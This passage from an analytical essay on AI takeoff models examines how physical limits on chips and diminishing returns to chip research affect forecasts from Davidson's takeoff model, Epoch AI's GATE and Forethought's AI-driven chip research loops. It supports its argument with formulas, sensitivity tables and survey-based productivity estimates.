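Two of the figures behind the 3 percent do not match others that Davidson gives. He puts the ratio of semiconductor revenue to research spending at six, but his figures of $550 billion and $70 billion give a ratio of nearly eight. He then assumes that revenue could grow to $30 trillion, which would imply $5 trillion of research, and halves this because the world spends only about $2 trillion on research of every kind. Earlier in the same section, however, he caps spending on computation at about $10 trillion a year. With revenue of $10 trillion and a ratio of eight, research would come to about $1.3 trillion, or 1.5 percent of gross world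 product. The 3 percent may be left over from an earlier draft.

The discrepancy probably matters little for takeoff. At 17 percent growth, research spending would take about 15 years to reach the lower cap and 21 to reach the higher one, even if the world economy didn't grow. After 21 years, cumulative research would be 8 times its starting value with the lower cap and 11 times with the higher one. With a headroom of 200 and the logarithmic formula, FLOP/$ would have improved about 100-fold with the lower cap and 120-fold with the higher one.

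### Davidson's answer to the objection about physical limits

An obvious objection to the FTM is that it overestimates future progress because today's chip technology is close to its limits. Davidson thinks this is plausible but not clearly true. He extrapolates from past returns instead of studying current technology or its successors in detail, but he gives some reasons why his extrapolation may not be too optimistic.

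Davidson points out that the FTM already makes each doubling of FLOP/$ take more research than the last, but at a constant r of 5.2 this slows progress very little. The falling r matters much more. Davidson calls it a conservative adjustment, which is fair compared with extrapolating the past. But any model with a ceiling needs r to fall, so how conservative the adjustment is depends on the ceiling and the formula. If the ceiling is 3 million times today's FLOP/$ and r follows the logarithmic formula, r would still be 3.5 after a 118-fold gain. If CMOS ran out at 200 times today's level with no replacement, the same formula would put r at about 0.5 after the same gain. A forecaster who chose a ceiling based on Landauer's limit would therefore miss most of the slowdown at the end of CMOS.

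Davidson also argues that a new kind of hardware could improve faster than the current one. This is possible, but a single r that declines smoothly can't represent it. Progress might nearly stop as CMOS runs out, then speed up again once manufacturers can mass-produce a successor. Over 50 years, a smooth decline might be a reasonable average of the slowdown and the recovery. But takeoff lasts only about five years in Davidson's central scenario, so it could happen entirely during the slowdown or entirely after the recovery.

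Recent data are too uncertain to distinguish a headroom of 200 from one of 3 million. If r was 5.2 in 2022 and cumulative research has grown by 5.4 percent a year since, r should now be about 4.2 with the smaller headroom or 4.8 with the larger. Prices from 2023 to 2025 suggest an r of about 7.4, which gives no sign of a decline, but the uncertainty in that figure is much larger than the gap between 4.2 and 4.8. By 2036, r would be about 2.5 with the smaller headroom and 4.0 with the larger, and ten more years of price data might reveal that difference.

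Nobody has done much to test the FTM as a whole either. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer calls the lack of validation a medium-severity problem and suggests starting the simulation in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following ten years. The reviewer admits this would be a weak test, because Davidson probably chose some of his values to fit that period. This is certainly true of r, since his estimate uses GPU prices from those years.

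### How much r and the ceiling change the results

According to the instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, each value has a conservative, a central and an aggressive setting, which correspond to the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of its distribution. The sensitivity analysis runs the simulation with one value at each end of its range and the rest at their central settings, then ranks the values by how much they change the length of takeoff. Epoch AI describes the published version of this analysis as "superficial".

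Davidson considers the computation needed to train AGI the most important uncertain value in the FTM, followed by the gap in effective compute between 20 and 100 percent automation. Open Philanthropy's summary attributes takeoffs of under a year mostly to a small gap that developers can cross by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. Using a larger share doesn't depend on r. The summary also mentions cases where AI has already automated much of AI research when takeoff begins, and r could matter a great deal in those.

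The reviewer warns that changing one value at a time can be misleading, because the effect of one value may depend on another. This problem applies to r and the ceiling. The table shows how FLOP/$ in the ten years after spending speeds up varies across Davidson's range of estimates for r, from 4.3 to 7.1. It again uses the logarithmic formula and assumes no research by AI.

| Headroom | Gain if r starts at 4.3 | Gain if r starts at 7.1 | Ratio |
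|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 37-fold | 390-fold | 10 |
| 3 million | 25-fold | 140-fold | 5.5 |
| 200 | 14-fold | 36-fold | 2.6 |

Testing r with a very high ceiling will show a larger effect than testing it with a low one. The reviewer proposes instead to measure each parameter's average effect across many settings of the others, and to report how pairs of parameters interact.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the ceiling slows takeoff. In five years of faster spending, FLOP/$ would rise 5.6-fold with no ceiling and 4.4-fold with a headroom of 200. The difference is about a tenth of an order of magnitude. Effective compute rises by four orders of magnitude in a five-year takeoff, so making up the difference would take less than two months. Davidson also considers a simpler calculation without AI automation, in which takeoff lasts eight years. The same ceiling would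 add about eight months to that takeoff.

These figures assume that chips still have all their headroom when investors speed up their spending. But the FTM's median date for AGI is in the 2040s, and chips may have used up much of that headroom by then. If cumulative research grows by 5 percent a year for 14 years before spending speeds up, FLOP/$ rises 14-fold with a headroom of 200, compared with 38-fold at constant r. By that point r has dropped to 2.6. In the next five years, FLOP/$ would only about double, instead of rising 5.6-fold. That would lengthen takeoff by roughly half a year, in addition to delaying its start. The ceiling therefore matters more if AGI takes a very large amount of computation to train, because chips will have to improve further before it arrives.

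All of these calculations leave out research done by AI, which could change the results drastically. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGI could speed up hardware research 100-fold. If all past research amounts to 20 years at the current rate, one year at 100 times that rate would add five times as much as all past research, raising the cumulative total sixfold. At a constant r, FLOP/$ would improve about 11,000-fold. With a headroom of 3 million it would improve about 1,000-fold, and with a headroom of 200 only about 80-fold.

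Most of this would happen around or after the arrival of AGI, so the ceiling could have little effect on the length of takeoff but still largely determine how many AI systems people could run afterwards. Using the new chips would take longer than designing them, because manufacturers would have to upgrade their factories or build new ones. The FTM includes a delay for this.

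## Hardware limits in GATE and in Forethought's account of AI-run chip research

The FTM sets the growth of human spending on chip research in advance, whatever that research yields. Two works from 2025 drop this assumption. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, a planner decides each year how much to spend on chip research, so spending responds to the hardware ceiling. The ceiling makes little difference to GATE's chips in the first ten years. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a feedback loop in which AI systems design better chips, which then run more AI systems. There, the ceiling could determine whether progress speeds up a few times over or several hundred times over, but only if laboratories and factories grow along with the number of AI researchers.

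### How GATE slows chip progress

GATE measures hardware efficiency, H, in FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware. Leaving out the ceiling, its growth rate is:

(dH/dt)/H = θ · H^(−φ_H) · I^(λ_H)

I is annual spending on chip research. The exponent φ_H is the 1−φ of earlier sections, so the returns parameter, as Erdil and colleagues define it, is λ_H/φ_H.

GATE then multiplies this growth rate by the share of the logarithmic distance to the ceiling that is still left:

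Λ = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

Λ starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100,000 times the starting value, a tenfold gain covers a fifth of the distance on a logarithmic scale, and the same research then produces 80 percent of the growth it otherwise would. The logarithmic formula used to illustrate the FTM applies a similar factor to r instead of the growth rate.

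GATE takes its estimate of returns, 5.2, from Davidson, but its default settings don't reproduce it. GATE divides 0.4, its λ for human researchers, by 5.2 to get a φ_H of 0.0769, but then sets λ_H to 0.14, its lower λ for money, so the ratio of λ_H to φ_H is only 1.8. Davidson's 5.2 was already a return on money, so φ_H should have been about 0.027 (0.14/5.2) to match it.

The mistake takes a long time to show because GATE sets θ so that chips initially improve by 27.5 percent a year. To maintain that rate, research spending would have to grow by 15 percent a year, rather than the 5.3 percent that an r of 5.2 implies. But without a ceiling, H would still be growing by about 20 percent a year after three decades if spending grew by only 5.4 percent a year.

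### Where GATE puts the ceiling

GATE's default ceiling is 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, compared with about 10^18 for an H100. The ceiling is based on the CMOS energy limit that Ho and colleagues estimated. At 5 × 10^15 operations per joule and one cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would buy roughly 10^24 operations, or 10^23 a year over ten years of use.

Much of this 100,000-fold headroom comes from lower arithmetic precision and cheaper electricity rather than better chips. The energy limit is for 4-bit arithmetic and the H100's figure is for 16-bit, which adds a factor of 16. Electricity at a tenth of today's price adds a factor of ten. With 16-bit arithmetic for both and electricity at ten cents, the same calculation gives a headroom of about 1,000, the bottom of the range of 1,000 to 10 million that GATE allows.

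The GATE paper suggests that users of its interactive model impose or relax the limits on hardware and software to see which one holds AI back. The table below gives solutions to the paper's hardware equation alone for several ceilings. It assumes that research spending grows by 5.4 percent a year and that the planner does not respond.

| Headroom | Gain in H after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
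|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9-fold | 36-fold | 97-fold |
| 100,000 (default) | 10-fold | 58-fold | 220-fold |
| 10 million | 11-fold | 72-fold | 340-fold |
| No ceiling | 13-fold | 130-fold | 1,100-fold |

Raising the headroom from 1,000 to 10 million makes chips only about a quarter better after ten years and 3.5 times better after 30. Even the most distant ceiling reduces the 30-year gain by two-thirds, though chips are then still 30,000 times below it. This happens because Λ starts to fall with the first improvement. The early slowdown comes from the formula, and nothing in physics requires it when the ceiling is that far away.

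### How the planner responds

GATE's planner divides the world's output among consumption, computer hardware, chip research, software research and other investment. It chooses the split that maximises the total value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

Such a planner funds chip research until another dollar of it is worth no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. By the growth equation, one more dollar raises the growth rate g by λ_H · g / I. If v is the value of raising H by one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, the planner stops where:

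I = λ_H · g · v

Spending is therefore proportional to how fast chips are improving. If the approaching ceiling has halved the growth that a given amount of research produces, and v stays the same, the planner cuts research spending to about 45 percent of its previous level.

Because λ_H is 0.14, cutting the budget by more than half slows chip progress by only about another tenth, from 50 percent of the old rate to 45 percent.

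Research spending may not fall in absolute terms either, because v also changes. A world that buys ten times as many chips gains about ten times as much from making each one 1 percent better. As AI automates more work in GATE, computation becomes more valuable and the economy grows, which can both raise research budgets even as returns fall. The clearer prediction is that research spending will shrink relative to spending on chips.

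Unlike a real company, the planner in the basic version of GATE also knows the future, including where the ceiling is. A company that mistook the end of CMOS for a temporary slowdown might keep its research budget up for years. A company might also cut research too early, because competitors can copy some of what it learns. GATE has an optional setting that accounts for benefits that go to others by lowering the returns the planner sees.

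### The limits on energy and heat

H_max limits how much computation a dollar of hardware can buy, but a rich enough world could still buy any amount. GATE therefore also limits total computation, because all the energy chips use ends up as heat, and the planet can only shed a limited amount of heat without warming.

The default limit is 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year. It assumes that chips operate at the CMOS energy limit and together use 1 percent of the energy that the Earth radiates in a year. If Q is the computation that the installed chips could do and L is the limit, the usable amount is:

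Q / (1 + Q/L)

About 91 percent of the installed chips' capacity is usable when that capacity is a tenth of the limit, but this falls to half when capacity equals the limit.

This limit is very far away. Even at the highest hardware efficiency, reaching it would take $2 quadrillion of hardware, or about 19 years of current world output. But chips in GATE are as energy-efficient from the start as they could ever be. At the H100's efficiency, the same energy would power only about 7 × 10^34 operations a year. If the number of chips grew much faster than their efficiency, heat and electricity would become a problem sooner than in GATE.

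GATE also makes fast expansion expensive. In a year when manufacturers add as much computing capacity as already exists, the new capacity costs ten times as much as it would without supply-chain bottlenecks. Better designs improve only the chips made afterwards, whereas better software also improves the performance of chips already in use.

### When AI systems design the chips they run on

In GATE, AI improves chips mostly by making the world richer, so that it can afford more research. In Forethought's chip technology feedback loop, AI systems do the research themselves. The loop covers design and research at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, but not building factories or producing chips.

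*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains when such a loop speeds up. Suppose AI does all chip research, annual world spending on chips is constant, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to FLOP/$. When cumulative research doubles, FLOP/$ rises by a factor of 2^r, and so does the AI labour available for the next doubling. That doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long.

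Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With r = 4, each doubling of research takes an eighth as long as the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so progress is exponential. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before.

This threshold doesn't depend on how productive the researchers are at the start. Making every AI researcher twice as fast halves the time each doubling takes but doesn't change the ratio between successive doubling times. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a different model, one that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. A loop can therefore be above the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and fast progress doesn't prove that a loop is above it.

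Davidson and colleagues start from an r of about 5 for chips. They cut it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the input to chip research. They then double it to 6, because cheaper computation lets developers train more capable AI as well as run more copies. Finally, they lower it to about 4, mostly because r should fall as the easier discoveries are used up, and partly because experts think the current technology is nearing its limits. They estimate very roughly a 65 percent chance that this loop alone would make progress accelerate, if people don't hold it back. The last two adjustments are guesses, so the figure of 4 is much less certain than the GPU prices it started from.

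### A falling r ends the acceleration early

A ceiling forces r toward zero, so r must eventually fall below 1. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve.

Growth in chip performance starts to slow before r falls to 1. Chip performance grows r times as fast as cumulative research. While r is above 1, cumulative research grows faster and faster, but each percentage point of that growth improves chips less as r falls. Eventually the fall in r outweighs the faster growth in research.

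If r follows the logarithmic formula, starting at 5.2 with a headroom of 200, growth in FLOP/$ peaks after a 27-fold gain, when r is still about 2. At that peak, FLOP/$ grows 3.8 times as fast as when AI took over the research. Cumulative research keeps accelerating until r falls to 1, after a 72-fold gain.

With a headroom of 3 million, growth peaks after a 63,000-fold gain, when it is about 340 times as fast as at the start. This would be an explosion, while the other case is a modest speed-up, even though both start with the same r and pass the same threshold.

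### Machines, experiments and factory time

Those figures assume that everything else chip research needs grows as fast as the supply of AI labour. A new transistor design needs test wafers, measuring equipment and time on factory machines. A million AI researchers can propose more experiments than a thousand, but if the amount of equipment stays the same, most of those experiments have to wait.

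The 60 percent adjustment only partly accounts for this, because each doubling of labour still increases research by 52 percent, however scarce equipment has become. Davidson sets a stricter limit in the FTM, guessing that unlimited AI labour with today's equipment would speed up hardware research by only about 100 times.

The next table combines the two using a CES function, the type of equation the FTM uses to combine inputs. Labour has a weight of 60 percent, and the remaining parameter is set so that unlimited labour multiplies research by 100. The last column gives the r the loop would need to keep accelerating.

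| AI labour, equipment fixed | Speed of research | Effect of 1% more labour | r needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.49% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 0.38% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.28% | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 0.19% | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | none is high enough |

As the loop runs, the r it needs goes up while the r it has goes down. The effect on the peak is severe:

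| Headroom | Equipment | Gain in FLOP/$ when growth peaks | Peak growth relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Keeps pace with AI labour | 27-fold | 3.8 times |
| 200 | Fixed | 4-fold | 1.2 times |
| 3 million | Keeps pace with AI labour | 63,000-fold | 340 times |
| 3 million | Fixed | 100-fold | 2.3 times |

With fixed equipment, growth only slightly more than doubles even with a headroom of 3 million, so the supply of equipment matters more than the physical ceiling. Both tables depend on Davidson's untested guess of 100 and leave out the gain from more capable AI.

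Equipment wouldn't stay fixed, because a company with thousands of tireless researchers would have good reason to buy more of it, but adding equipment takes time. *GATE* cites a study of 635 factory projects in which the time from the start of construction to production was between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. Physical delays also limit speed in a way the equations ignore. If each round of the loop includes building a factory line, making chips and installing them in data centres, a round takes at least as long as those steps, however quickly the AI researchers think.

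Chip design research depends less on factories than transistor research does, because designers can test much of a circuit in simulation. AI could therefore speed up progress in chip design but not in transistors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the equivalent result for algorithms a "growth spurt". If AI can reduce only half the cost of a computation, even eliminating that half only doubles efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI starts to help with the rest.

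### What AI had contributed by late 2026

AI has already helped design chips, though the reported gains are small compared with the yearly improvement in chips. Google said in 2024 that AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges the blocks of a circuit, had shortened the wiring in the blocks it placed by about 3 to 6 percent compared with its engineers' layouts, over three generations of Google's AI chips. Other researchers dispute whether the method is better than existing layout software. Shortening wires by 6 percent cuts the energy lost in them by about 6 percent, and doubling their energy efficiency would take about a dozen successive gains of that size.

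There is much more evidence on how AI helps with software and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2026 survey, staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated their own productivity gain from AI at about four times. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

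They use such figures to test whether AI research has become a self-sustaining loop, meaning one in which progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research corresponds to r. They estimate it at about 1 for algorithms, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and find that a model gains about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

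Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 percent per point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, a little over half the threshold for the loop. If productivity doubled instead, the product would be 0.28. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

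From a calculation they call very rough, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their estimate covers algorithms and leaves chip research to future work, so it doesn't show that the chip loop is too weak. The same condition gives quite a different threshold for chips. With r at 5.2 instead of 1, each point on the index would have to make chip research only about 3 percent more productive, which compounds to a factor of 1.6 over 16 points. If r had fallen to 1.8, each point would have to add 8.5 percent, which compounds to nearly a factor of four.

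Chip research therefore needs much less help from AI than algorithm research does to pass the threshold, as long as its returns stay high. It is unclear whether AI will help that much, because a survey of people who write software is weak evidence about engineers who have to wait for test wafers. Progress also wouldn't become fast as soon as chip research passed the threshold, because any increase in research takes time to have an effect.

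### Does the ceiling stop the loop early?

The best evidence of diminishing returns to chip research comes from manufacturing. TSMC's recent nodes imply an r of 1.0 to 1.6 for chip density. If thinking makes up 60 percent of the research input, the feedback loop's strength for density is only 0.6 to 1.0, so automating that research might not produce any acceleration. Counting the benefit of more capable AI might double those figures to between about 1.2 and 2, which would be enough for some acceleration. Chip design has had higher returns, but partly because of one-time gains from matrix units and shorter number formats.

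AI researchers may also find the easy improvements first and then run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Early results from such an agent would make the loop look stronger than it is. Within CMOS, the remaining headroom is probably about a hundredfold, which would limit even a strong loop.

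AI-run chip research could still progress beyond the limits of CMOS if AI systems can design a successor and bring it into production. Hardware might then improve by a factor of thousands or even millions. AI labour could make such a project much cheaper, which matters because companies have been reluctant to pay for decades of work on reversible circuits or other unproven technologies. But a successor needs new materials and manufacturing processes, and this is the kind of research that depends most on equipment.

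Forethought's other loops could relieve that shortage. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips, and Davidson and colleagues think this loop alone has about an 80 percent chance of making progress accelerate. They also point out that the r values of loops running together add up. If r had fallen to 0.5 for chips and was 0.8 for software, neither loop could accelerate alone, but their combined r would be 1.3, so AI progress could still accelerate.

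Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, and that producing more chips could raise it by about five using energy captured on Earth. Both estimates are rough, but they are much larger than the two orders of magnitude Forethought expects from better chips within CMOS.

The loops may depend on one another more than a sum of r values suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped most at large scales of computation. In an extreme case they describe, algorithms can improve AI only up to a level set by the available computing power, and further work on software achieves nothing until computing power increases. If reality is similar, a stall in chip technology would also slow software progress, unless companies compensated by building many more chips.
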